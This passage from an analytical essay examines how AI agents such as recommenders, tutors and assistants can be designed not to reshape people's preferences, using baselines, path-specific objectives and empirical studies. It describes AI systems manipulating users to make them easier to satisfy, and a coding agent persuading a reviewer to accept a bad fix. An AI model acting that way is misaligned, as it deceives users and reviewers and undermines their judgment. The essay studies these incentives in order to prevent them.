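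Carroll and colleagues use a run-on baseline in their formula for natural-shifts reward, and they list the path-specific objective as an example of the same approach. However, all three estimates that Farquhar and colleagues propose are stepwise, because they start from the state of the world and the person at the time of the decision. Even their "fixed state" is the person's state at that time. Farquhar and colleagues also criticise the remedy by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, which moved recommenders between groups of users. They say it gave poor results over many steps because it let the comparison groups drift apart instead of matching them to the starting point of each new decision.

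Their own recommender experiment is less consistent, because the fixed-state version used the users' initial preferences throughout, as an agent tied to their initial state would. All three versions gave similar results, but the baseline affected only which recommenders were copied. Between rounds of copying, each recommender kept learning from real clicks, so even the fixed-baseline version could keep up with its users' current tastes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an agent guided only by preferences its user no longer has.

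### The ice cream and the river

A smaller example from Farquhar and colleagues shows why they want the agent to adapt. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river to clear the short path, which changes the delicate state, the person's position.

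A standard agent pushes the person out of the way and gets a return of 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person had stayed on the path, in which case the short route achieves nothing, so it takes the long route and gets 1. The low return is deliberate because the example assumes that the reward function omits something important. When the researchers subtracted 11 points for pushing the person, the standard agent's return fell to −1 and the path-specific agent's stayed at 1.

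Farquhar and colleagues then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake. When this happened, the agent took the short path, which was now clear, since taking the long one would not have helped the person in the river. Its average return rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. They think this behavior is often what a designer would want, and they point out that an agent that never took the short path would have scored lower, even with the penalty counted.

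The agent adapts only because its baseline is stepwise. If it kept assuming that the person was still on the path, it would detour around an empty path, much as the agent whose baseline is tied to the start plays pop to someone who now prefers jazz.

But the example makes adapting look easier to justify than it is with preferences. The person in the river does not judge anything, and the ice cream is worth the same wherever they are. When an agent adapts to changed preferences, it lets the changed person judge what it does.

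Even with the stepwise baseline, choosing among agents by their return can reward changes to the delicate state that no agent aimed at. The clumsy agent has no reason to barge anyone, but it sometimes does, and it earns more than the careful one as a result. A developer who built several agents and kept the one with the highest return would therefore keep the clumsy one. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in the recommender experiment by using the corrected score to select agents.

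### Lessons from research on side effects

Researchers trying to stop agents from causing damage that their instructions don't mention have faced the same choice of baseline. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Turner and by Krakovna on this problem. An impact penalty compares the world with a baseline, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that a poorly chosen baseline can itself create bad incentives. Two of these incentives, interference and offsetting, are easy to reproduce with people's preferences.

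Interference means preventing changes that would have happened without the agent. If a music service is penalized for any difference between a listener's current tastes and her starting ones, it gains by hiding the jazz records her friend recommends. A run-on baseline, which estimates how her tastes would have changed without the service, can avoid this by including the friend's influence. But it may lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them get over a fear of flying, and it succeeds. Without the assistant they would still be afraid, so once it has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by making them afraid again.

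A stepwise baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. Someone who has just lost a fear would stay unafraid, so the agent gains nothing by bringing the fear back. But if the agent had caused the fear by accident, the penalty for departing from the baseline would likewise give it no reason to help the person overcome it.

A path-specific objective includes no penalty, so it avoids both incentives, but another problem still applies. The 2018 paper warns that if inaction means literally doing nothing, a stepwise baseline does not penalize any side effect that doing nothing would also cause. For a car on a bend, doing nothing means leaving the road, and most other damage looks acceptable by comparison. The paper mentions "following the road" as a better default, but adds that it is hard to define a sensible default that works for every task.

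A similar problem arises for people who have come to rely on an agent. Suppose Alice has let her assistant plan every meal for three years. If it stopped working tonight, she might panic and want a takeaway. With a stepwise baseline of doing nothing, the assistant would choose dinner by what this panicked Alice wants, although she is no freer of its influence than the real Alice. A better default might be for the assistant to keep planning meals in some plain, agreed way, but somebody would have to decide what that was.

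### Derek and Bob again

Derek's assistant makes him a poet because the uninfluenced Derek never learns that he would hate it. Restarting the forecast at each step, called a stepwise baseline, might seem to help, since the calculation then includes Derek's actual unhappiness as soon as he feels it. Carroll and colleagues worked out what happens when the agent replans at every step from the person's present state. The table compares the results for natural-shifts reward, with an agent that plans at least two steps ahead.

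| Example | Run-on baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Derek the would-be poet | Makes him a poet and keeps him one | Makes him a poet and keeps him one |
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone, unless he already believes them |
| The news reader | Shows clickbait | Shows clickbait |
| Diana on the couch | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone while she is tired, but nudges her once she is energised |

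The stepwise baseline doesn't help Derek. If the assistant stopped encouraging him, he would give up poetry and his old ambition to be a poet would return. So when he is miserable, the forecast is that he will soon want to be a poet again, and the assistant keeps him writing poetry for the sake of that future Derek.

An agent that looks only one step ahead does let Derek stop, but only after he has become unhappy, because it relies on his judgment at that moment. Once he has stopped and his ambition has returned, the agent has the same reason as before to make him a poet. The harm counts under the stepwise baseline when it happens, but the agent then repeats it because the restarted forecast includes nothing that Derek learned.

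Suppose a friend has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the agent plans three steps ahead. If the agent stops showing him the theories, he will revert by the next step. The agent therefore scores the first step of each plan by believing Bob's preferences and the other two by natural Bob's. Showing him the theories once more and then stopping scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, while stopping immediately scores −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. So the agent shows him the theories and plans to stop at the next step. But by then he still believes them, so the calculation comes out the same way, and the agent keeps putting off stopping indefinitely.

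The choice of baseline makes no difference to Bob until an accident or somebody else's influence has changed him. After that, the stepwise agent can preserve the change indefinitely. A run-on baseline that started with natural Bob would end this at once.

Developers may end up with something like a stepwise baseline without planning to. If a company asks its users what they want every few months and retrains its system on the answers, each round starts from people the previous system has influenced. Carroll and colleagues warn that such retraining may not free someone whose preferences have become locked in, because they may ask for more of the same.

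### Someone who sees random content

In their 2022 recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues simulate a user who receives random recommendations, which they describe as an approximation to having no recommender. Random recommendations still influence people, even though they follow no strategy.

In the 2022 simulation, the "natural" users were those given random recommendations. Their tastes stayed fairly spread out but still drifted from around 130 degrees towards 80, while the recommender trained over a long horizon pushed users' tastes the other way, towards 270. The natural users drifted partly because the simulation assumed that each user expected future recommendations to resemble the most common items in the current selection, and tended to adopt tastes that such recommendations would satisfy. Random recommendations also shifted tastes in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment.

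The simulated users in the 2022 paper also had to choose an item from every selection they were shown. Carroll and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing. Without that option, the uninfluenced user in the simulation can never stop using the app.

A listener left alone would be quite different from one given random songs. Without a music service, she might hear the radio at work and whatever her friends play. A year of random songs could give her much broader tastes than that would, or put her off music altogether. An agent that served her as she would be after that year would be choosing songs for someone shaped by an experience that almost nobody has.

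Random content is good enough for testing whether a method removes the incentive to change people. But the results are weak evidence about whether the agent would serve people well, because the people whose preferences it used had been shown random content rather than left alone.

### Errors in the estimate

On a real platform, a model would have to estimate the uninfluenced user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues distinguish two versions of this task. The first, which corresponds to a stepwise baseline, predicts how a user's tastes would develop from today under a different recommender. The second, which corresponds to a run-on baseline, estimates how those tastes would have developed if the user had started with the different recommender. They warn that predicting forward from today can miss harmful effects, because earlier recommendations may already have pushed users' tastes to extremes.

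It is harder to estimate what a user's preferences would be if they had used a different recommender from the start. The 2022 method uses two neural networks to do this. The first estimates the user's starting preferences from their later choices, and the second simulates how those preferences would have developed under the other recommender. No dataset shows the same user under both recommenders, so the researchers trained the second network to reconstruct what users actually did from their estimated starting preferences. The method leaves out anything else that was in the user's mind at the start. In tests, its estimates were generally somewhat worse than those for the other tasks.

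The researchers could measure the errors because they had written the simulated users themselves. They scored the long-horizon recommender by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. Its true score was −1.09, but the learned model's estimate was 2.05, almost the same as the true score of the recommender with a one-step horizon (2.01). For a long-horizon recommender trained with penalties for shifting users' tastes, the true score was 4.57 and the estimate was 3.88.

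The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, which may be enough for a developer choosing between two systems. But they put the difference at 1.83 points instead of 5.66, mostly because they overrated the manipulative recommender. One possible reason is that the model was trained on data from recommenders that chose largely at random, so the data included little behaviour like the kind being evaluated. A real company could face the same problem with any system that influences people in new ways.

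A company would also find such errors hard to detect. It can check whether a model predicts what users choose, but different preferences can lead to the same choices. The 2022 method avoids this problem by assuming the designer already knows how preferences turn into choices. When the researchers deliberately made this assumption wrong, the model predicted choices less accurately, which would at least warn a developer that something was wrong. No comparable check exists for the preferences a user would have had if their life had gone differently.

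An error that the agent can't affect gives it no incentive to manipulate anyone, but it can still lead to years of bad service, especially with a run-on baseline. Suppose the model overestimates by 0.05 points a month how quickly the listener would have come to like jazz on her own. After five years, the error is 3 points, enough to reverse her original preference for pop. A stepwise baseline that looks a month ahead would be wrong by only 0.05 points, because it starts again from her actual tastes each time. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to restart the forecast often, even though restarting also lets accidental changes become the standard.

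### Life without the agent

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a do-nothing policy is hard to specify in practice, and they recommend extra caution about influence where specifying one is especially hard. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content also need a neutral comparison, and they disagree about which to use. According to Carroll and colleagues, the most common choice may be a feed that shows the newest posts first. Other studies compare an algorithm with a different recommender, random recommendations, or no platform.

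These comparisons describe different people. A feed of the newest posts favours the friends who post most often, so someone who used it for a year might end up with those friends' tastes. A researcher can study life without a platform by asking people to leave it for a few weeks, which resembles a stepwise baseline. A run-on baseline resembles never having joined, and someone who never joined is not the same as someone who has just left.

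The longer someone uses an agent, the less the second comparison has to do with them. After ten years without her assistant, Alice might have had a different job, lived in another city and married someone else. A designer could still ask what this other Alice would think of the meals the real Alice eats with her family, but the answer would depend mostly on the forecast's assumptions, and very little evidence about the real Alice could correct it.

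The designer must also decide what counts as the agent. Suppose the developer replaces Alice's assistant with a new model every year. If each model counts as a new agent, the run-on baseline restarts with every upgrade, beginning from Alice as the previous model has changed her. Ten models could then each change her a little without any of them being responsible for the total. Treating them all as one agent would avoid this, but the developer would have to keep a record of her earliest preferences and continue the forecast across every version.

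Other AI systems make the problem worse, because each agent's baseline leaves out only its own influence. Suppose Bob uses two recommenders, and both show him conspiracy theories at all three steps. Each designer works out what Bob would want without that designer's system, but with the other still running. In both calculations, the other system has made him a believer by the second step. Each recommender therefore scores 100 for showing him the theories and −190 for doing nothing, just as if a friend had convinced him, and together they keep him a believer.

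If both recommenders had left Bob alone, each would have scored 30 and would have gained nothing by changing. The design therefore allows either outcome, and which one Bob gets may depend on how the recommenders started.

A shared baseline that left out every AI system would prevent the two recommenders from justifying each other in this way. Their developers would have to agree on it and predict what people would be like without any such systems, which becomes harder as fewer people live without them. A shared baseline would also leave out influence Bob might value. If another company's AI tutor had taught him how to check a source, both recommenders would have to serve a Bob who had never learned to do so.

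## Whether such an agent can still teach

Teaching changes the pupil, so a score based on what the pupil would have wanted without the agent's influence leaves out much of what a good lesson achieves. Carroll and colleagues list this as a weakness of natural-shifts reward, because the agent gets no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway.

Suppose an AI tutor works with a pupil for two periods and can either do her homework or teach her to do it herself. Doing the homework is worth 5 in each period. A lesson is worth only 2 at first, because it is hard work and the homework suffers, but it makes the second period worth 10, because the pupil now understands the subject and enjoys it. An ordinary agent that plans over both periods teaches her.

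Now suppose the designer treats the pupil's state of mind as delicate and uses a path-specific objective. The agent then calculates as if her state of mind were what it would have been without the lesson. An untaught pupil gets 5 from the second period, so the agent no longer gains by teaching her.

| Choice in the first period | Actual total | Total with the pupil held at her untaught state |
|---|---|---|
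| Do the homework | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Teach | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

The agent does the homework, although teaching would have been worth 2 points more. It may correctly predict that the lesson would work, but the prediction doesn't affect the score.

A longer relationship doesn't help. Let $h$ be the value of doing the homework for one period, $\ell$ the value of the lesson, and $g$ the value of each later period with a pupil who has learned something. Over $T$ periods, an ordinary agent teaches when

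$$\ell + (T-1)g > Th.$$

The path-specific agent replaces $g$ with $h$, so the condition becomes $\ell > h$, which doesn't depend on the number of periods or the value of what the pupil learns. Over ten periods, the lesson would bring 92 points and doing the homework would bring 50, but the path-specific agent scores the lesson at 47, so it still does the homework.

An agent tied to a person's starting preferences may gain by preventing them from learning. Carroll and colleagues give an example based on a cooperative cooking game, in which a player comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A player who at first likes only delivering finished dishes might drop an onion into a pot while passing and begin to enjoy that too. A robot that maximises reward as defined by the player's initial preferences has a reason to block their way to the onions, because a player who likes handling onions will deliver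 fewer dishes. This is true even when using an onion would raise the team's score.

A path-specific objective avoids this because its calculation also predicts the player's later behaviour from the tastes it holds fixed. The AI tutor therefore gains nothing by keeping its pupil ignorant. If a human teacher gives her the lesson instead, a tutor with a stepwise baseline will start its next calculation from what she now knows and likes, and serve her well.

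### Paying for the lesson

A developer who wants the tutor to teach can reward it for giving lessons. With a bonus of 4 points, the lesson scores 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 and the homework scores 10, so the agent teaches. The bonus depends only on what the agent does, so it doesn't create an incentive to change the pupil.

But the agent still scores no higher if the lesson works. Suppose it can choose between exercises, which the pupil dislikes but learns from, and an entertaining video, which she likes slightly more but learns nothing from. If the exercises are worth 2 at the time and the video 3, and both earn the bonus of 9, the totals are 11 and 12, so the agent shows the video.

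The developer can correct this by giving a larger bonus for exercises, which requires knowing that exercises work better. The developer can also reward the agent for explaining something again when the pupil looks confused, since the agent can respond to her current state. But the developer can't reward the agent for the pupil's marks in next month's test, because those depend on what she has learned, and the calculation assumes that she has learned nothing from the agent.

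The agent can therefore teach about as well as its developer can describe good teaching. It won't discover new methods by trial and error, whether better ones or harmful ones such as frightening pupils to raise their marks. A company could run its own trials, see which lessons work, and adjust the bonuses. If it automated this and kept whichever version produced the best marks, it would bring back the search for effective influence that the design was meant to remove, with the company's automated process doing the searching instead of the agent.

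### Treating knowledge as robust

The tutor example treats the pupil's whole state of mind as delicate. A less drastic design would protect only her preferences and let the agent use her knowledge and skills freely. This fits the method of Farquhar and colleagues, in which the designer chooses which parts of the world are delicate. In their recommender experiment, they protected users' tastes but not their loyalty.

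Whether this justifies the lesson depends on why the second period improves. Its score rises from 5 to 10 partly because the pupil can do more and partly because she likes the subject more. If her new ability accounts for $k$ of the extra 5 points, the lesson scores $2 + 5 + k$, which exceeds 10 only when $k$ is greater than 3. A lesson in long division might meet this condition, but a course in music appreciation probably won't, because its main purpose is to change what the pupil enjoys.

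So the narrower design largely works for practical skills, but it works less well for beliefs. When the assistant soothed Alice, it may also have changed her belief about how much her diet could hurt her. Bob's conspiracy theories are beliefs too. If beliefs count as knowledge that the agent may use freely, the agent can again gain by making people believe whatever makes them easiest to satisfy.

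The designer could respond by counting only true beliefs as knowledge. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective of this kind, which would evaluate each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so the agent would gain nothing by deceiving them. Someone then has to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easy in arithmetic, harder in nutrition, and harder still in politics. Even a truthful agent could influence the person by choosing which truths to mention.

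A second difficulty is measuring preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that learns preferences from behaviour and may infer that a weak chess player is losing on purpose. A tutor that made this mistake would treat the pupil's lack of skill as a preference to be protected.

Knowledge and preferences also change together. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in which a distant risk has come true. In a trial with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In a second trial, with 894 participants, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read a story written by an expert or used the system to write about something unrelated.

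The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the experts' stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). They also raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and for satellite security by 0.54, again compared with the experts' stories. In the first trial, the change in attitudes came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject beforehand.

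Those participants may have learned something about what a policy would mean for them, or the system may have persuaded them with a vivid story. A designer who wanted to reward the first effect and not the second would need to know how much of the change came from each. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that most of the effect on attitudes came through how close the risk felt and how absorbing the story was, but warn that their data can't establish that these factors caused the change.

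The path-specific calculation deals with this by cutting the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state. If knowledge is robust and preferences are delicate, the agent plans as if learning never changed what anyone wants. An agent tutoring a medical student, for example, would ignore that anatomy lessons might put her off surgery or make her love it.

### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

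Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula can distinguish teaching from manipulation using only the structure of the problem, without a designer having to classify each part of a person's mind. Their argument compares Bob's case with that of Diana, the tired woman on the couch.

| State of mind | Rating if the AI leaves them alone | Rating if the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
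| Believing Bob, energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

In both cases, acting puts the person in the second state of mind, and leaving them alone returns them to the first. Many people would still nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single problem that begins at random as either Bob's or Diana's. If both intuitions are right, any rule that uses only this shared structure gives the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

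An obvious reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy. Diana may have bought the trainer because she knew she would get tired. If the model included these facts, the two cases would no longer be identical.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on missing facts. They answer that including every relevant fact and getting people to reflect it in their ratings will be very hard in practice, so a real system could easily learn the same or very similar numbers for two situations that call for opposite behaviour. That is reasonable, but a better answer is that the designer has to supply a judgment about which facts matter as well as the facts themselves. If the designer adds a variable that records whether the material shown is true, the formula still needs an instruction to treat true material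 differently, because simply adding up ratings would ignore the variable unless somebody's ratings depended on it.

The argument rules out a neutral formula that would work everywhere, but a company can still build a decent fitness trainer by deciding that Diana's wish to be fit counts and writing that into the objective. This is harder for a general assistant that talks to people about everything, because nobody can list in advance all the changes it might cause.

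The argument also needs both intuitions, and the one about Diana is shaky. Carroll and colleagues mark nudging her as hard to assess and leaving her alone as more or less acceptable. If the trainer should respect her wish to stay on the couch, one rule fits both cases. A six-year-old who hates learning to read would make a stronger example. He might give the same ratings as tired Diana at first and energised Diana later, but few parents would cancel the lessons. Part of the reason is his age, which is also missing from the ratings.

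### How a change comes about

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, looks at the process that changes someone's values to tell whether the change is legitimate. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values are malleable, that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them, and that only some changes are legitimate. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

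Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it too. Both end up with the same taste, so the value of loving jazz can't distinguish the cases. Ammann distinguishes them by how far each person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

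In a third case, a recommender shows Finley a lot of videos about jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed with it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything either, and the company's interest in keeping people watching shaped the recommendations. Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Ammann's test gives us useful questions about Bob and Diana, such as whether Diana chose the trainer and can turn it off, and whether Bob asked for the material and could still reject it after a week. But the test is incomplete, as she says herself, and she wants to examine it further in parenting and education. Schoolchildren don't choose to go to school and can't leave. Becoming a parent changes people's values, and they can't stop halfway, but few would call the change illegitimate.

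The second half of Ammann's conclusion is the harder one for an agent that serves the uninfluenced person. She describes George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant works only from the values George already has, he is less likely to find things he would have to learn to value. A path-specific agent has no incentive to hold George back, but it also has no reason to suggest concerts that would bore him the first three times he went. This hardly matters when a person gets most suggestions from friends, but if most came from the assistant, the neglect could have much the same effect as obstruction.

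### Trying to value something new

Daniel wanted to change, and the philosopher Agnes Callard gives reasons to doubt that an agent could help him simply by serving the preferences he already had. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes two ways people make progress with their values. A self-cultivator acquires beliefs, skills or habits that serve what she already cares about, while an aspirant acquires new values. Callard also insists that aspiration is the person's own work, unlike a change that somebody else brings about in her.

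A pupil who learns algebra because she wants to be an engineer is a self-cultivator. An agent that serves her present preferences can count the lessons as helping her, at least if the designer treats her skill as robust. Daniel, by contrast, is an aspirant. He knows that his appreciation of jazz is defective and feels a need to improve it. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that an aspirant acts on a special kind of reason. Daniel's reason partly reflects what appeals to him now, such as his friend's enthusiasm, and partly the value he hopes to see later.

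Callard holds that learning to value something new can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has. If she is right, no calculation that starts from untaught Daniel's desires will fully capture his reason for going to concerts, however accurately the agent predicts those desires. Informed-desire accounts face the same difficulty when they extrapolate what someone would want from their current desires.

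Even a path-specific agent could teach Daniel if he had an ordinary desire to find out what his friend hears in jazz, which the concerts would satisfy. If that desire raised the value of a lesson from 2 to 6, the lesson would be worth more than the 5 points for doing the homework. But Daniel also wants to come to love the music, and the calculation holds fixed the part of his mind which that wish is about, so the agent gets credit for taking him to the concert but not for his coming to enjoy it.

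In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks whether anyone can create a new self. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person hasn't really changed, but if they don't, it is hard to see how the person could have made the change herself. Callard answers that the aspirant takes guidance from the person she is trying to become, whom she doesn't yet fully understand. A human teacher can help by taking the pupil's early, clumsy interest seriously. An agent could do the same if its developer rewarded it for helping people with changes they have begun themselves. It would then need to distinguish a pupil's own interest from one it had planted.

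### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Some of the best evidence on how much people would lose if AI agents stopped trying to change their minds comes from conversations about conspiracy theories, which are also relevant to Bob's case. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then had a three-round conversation with each person, lasting 8.4 minutes on average. It used the person's own evidence to argue against the theory with a randomly chosen group, and discussed something unrelated with the rest.

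Belief, measured from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their conspiracy theory with the model than among those who did not. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory no longer leaned towards believing it, compared with 2.4% of the others. The effect lasted at least two months. It was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the model had not discussed, also fell slightly.

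These figures come from the original paper, which had errors. According to Phelan's summary of a notice from the journal *Science*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a file-merging error had added stray rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers reanalysed the data and say the findings stand. Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, updated in September 2026, includes 2,044 people in the main analyses and still shows a reduction of about 20%.

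Later experiments make it unlikely that the result was a product of those errors:

| Experiment | Participants | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* | 1,224 US adults who believed such a theory | Belief fell substantially, and people who had disliked Jews came to view them more favourably |
| Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), *Dialogues on Democracy* | 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud | Belief fell, most of all among the firmest believers |
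| *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* | 955 people | The conversations worked even when people took the AI for a human |
| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* | 789 US adults, days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 | The model could reduce belief in theories that had only just appeared |

Several of these studies share researchers, so they aren't fully independent. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes the most recent work on emerging conspiracy theories.

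The conversations seem to work mainly by giving people facts. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted in most versions. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, arguments the model tailored to people's values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information. These results make the change in people's views look more like teaching than like Bob's conversion.

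An agent that served the uninfluenced believer would have no reason to start such a conversation, because the person judging it would still believe the theory. GPT-4 Turbo had no such incentive either, since the researchers instructed it to persuade people and didn't train it on the resulting changes in belief. Somebody has to decide that the conversation should take place, and the model has to be able to hold it. A path-specific agent could also hold one if its developer rewarded it for accurate answers to questions about the theory.

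*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told language models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who had heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those who had heard the case against it, and trusted AI more afterwards.

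A developer who rewarded the model for its users' ratings would therefore have favoured the misleading version. Instructing the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories, and later corrections reversed the damage. This supports rewarding a tutor for how it teaches, provided it is accurate, over rewarding it for how pupils feel about the lesson. It is weaker support for leaving all influence out of the score, because the accuracy instruction limited the harmful conversations without preventing the helpful ones.

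## What the design costs in usefulness

An agent that ignores one way of earning reward can't earn more than an agent that uses every way, if both maximise their objectives perfectly. An agent that serves the uninfluenced person will therefore usually score worse on any measure that counts the actual person's reactions. How much worse depends on the task, and some of the missing reward may be something nobody should have wanted.

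### The penalised recommender

The most detailed figures come from the 2022 simulation in which a long-horizon recommender moved its users' tastes to where they were easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also trained versions that were penalized for doing this. They began with 10,000 ten-step histories of simulated users interacting with earlier recommenders. At each step, a user saw a selection of items and chose one. The researchers used 7,500 histories to train a neural network to predict how preferences change, and the rest to test it. The histories given to the network contained only selections and choices, so it had to learn which preferences would explain each user's next choice.

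The new recommenders were trained to maximise the sum of three scores:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \left(F_t^{\text{now}} + w_1 F_t^{\text{start}} + w_2 F_t^{\text{random}}\right).$$

Each $F$ measures how well, on average, the item a user chooses under recommender $\pi$ suits a set of preferences. The first term uses the user's actual preferences at that moment, the second uses their starting preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The researchers set the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ so that all three terms counted equally. They call this a penalty because it is equivalent to subtracting points from ordinary engagement when an item suits the user's actual preferences better than it suits the other two sets.

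The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users. These recommenders trained on the true rules of the simulation, without the learned model.

| Preferences used for scoring | One-step, ordinary | One-step, penalised | Long-horizon, ordinary | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
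| Sum | 9.69 | 12.90 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty reduced engagement under actual preferences by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would call that loss slight, although Carroll and colleagues do. The score under starting preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the score under natural preferences (those formed under random recommendations) rose from −1.09 to 4.57.

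The loss is smaller relative to the ordinary one-step recommender, which is closer to how companies have traditionally built these systems. That recommender scored 5.71 for engagement, and the penalised long-horizon version scored only 8% lower. Adding the penalty to the one-step recommender raised its engagement to 6.20, but the researchers describe that system's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so the gain may be luck.

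A real company doesn't know the true rules by which its users change, so the researchers also trained long-horizon recommenders inside the learned model and then tested them on the true simulated users. Engagement was 6.40 without the penalty and 5.48 with it, which is 14% lower. The gap was smaller than before, mainly because the ordinary recommender got less engagement. That recommender was no less manipulative, since its score under starting preferences fell to −1.24. The penalised recommender lost little from training on an imperfect model and still scored 4.43 under natural preferences.

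### What the lost engagement was worth

The 30% figure overstates the loss if the extra engagement came from altered tastes, which the researchers designed the simulation to allow. The choices made by users of the ordinary long-horizon recommender had slightly negative value when judged by those users' starting preferences. If a company creates a craving and then satisfies it, we might not count the satisfaction as a benefit, and on that view users lose nothing from a system that does neither.

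But without the penalty, the changed users did get more of what they wanted at the time. Saying that they lost nothing under the penalty assumes that their altered preferences don't count, and anyone who thinks an agent should serve the actual person rejects that assumption. More accurate simulation wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which row matters. The bottom row isn't a neutral compromise either, because it gives two thirds of the weight to preferences free of the recommender's influence, and the penalised systems were trained to maximise it.

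The penalised recommender also differs from a pure path-specific agent, which has no incentive to change users' tastes or to preserve them. A third of the recommender's score comes from the actual user's preferences, so it can raise its score by making users easier to please. The other two terms reward it for keeping tastes as they are, as an impact penalty does.

An agent that ignored users' actual preferences altogether might lose more engagement than the penalised long-horizon recommender did. The items users chose under that recommender already suited their starting tastes (6.21) better than their tastes when they chose (5.28). Farquhar and colleagues found no meaningful loss of accuracy in their recommender experiment, but their recommenders kept learning from real clicks.

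### How much of the value passes through the person's mind

The possible loss has a simple upper limit. Let $V(\pi)$ be the total value of a policy by the ordinary reward, and let $D(\pi)$ be its value when the calculation holds the person's mind at the baseline. The difference, $M(\pi) = V(\pi) - D(\pi)$, is the value the policy gains by changing the person. An ordinary agent picks the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest $V$, and a path-specific agent picks the policy $\pi_D$ with the highest $D$. Since $D(\pi_D) \geq D(\pi^*)$,

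$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_D) \leq M(\pi^*) - M(\pi_D).$$

The design therefore reduces usefulness by at most the difference between what the two agents gain by changing the person. If neither agent can gain much that way, the reduction is small.

When someone asks an agent to book the cheapest flight that lands before noon, the ticket is worth the same to them whether or not the agent has changed their mind about anything. Fixing code is similar, because the program either works or it doesn't. A path-specific agent can do nearly all tasks like these, whereas a rule that gives every possible version of the user a veto often forces the agent to do nothing.

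Even in coding, some of an agent's usefulness depends on what people believe. A coding agent may need a reviewer to approve its changes, and an ordinary agent could gain by persuading the reviewer that a bad fix is good. If the reviewer's beliefs are delicate, the design removes this incentive, along with the incentive to persuade the reviewer that a good fix is good. The developer would have to reward clear and accurate explanations separately.

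Much of a recommender's value can come from changing what people like. Helping someone come to love jazz requires changing their taste, while finding another song for someone who already loves it doesn't. How much less useful the design makes a music service depends on which of these its listeners want. A listener who wants background music for work would lose little, but one who joined to broaden their taste could lose most of what they came for.

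In tutoring and therapy, nearly all the value comes from changing the person. The tutor that did its pupil's homework is one example. An agent that treats a fear of flying has almost nothing to offer if its calculation assumes that the fear will stay. As with lessons, the developer could reward the agent for providing the treatment but not for the recovery. People in therapy may also be among the easiest to manipulate, so the design loses the most usefulness where its protection may be most needed.

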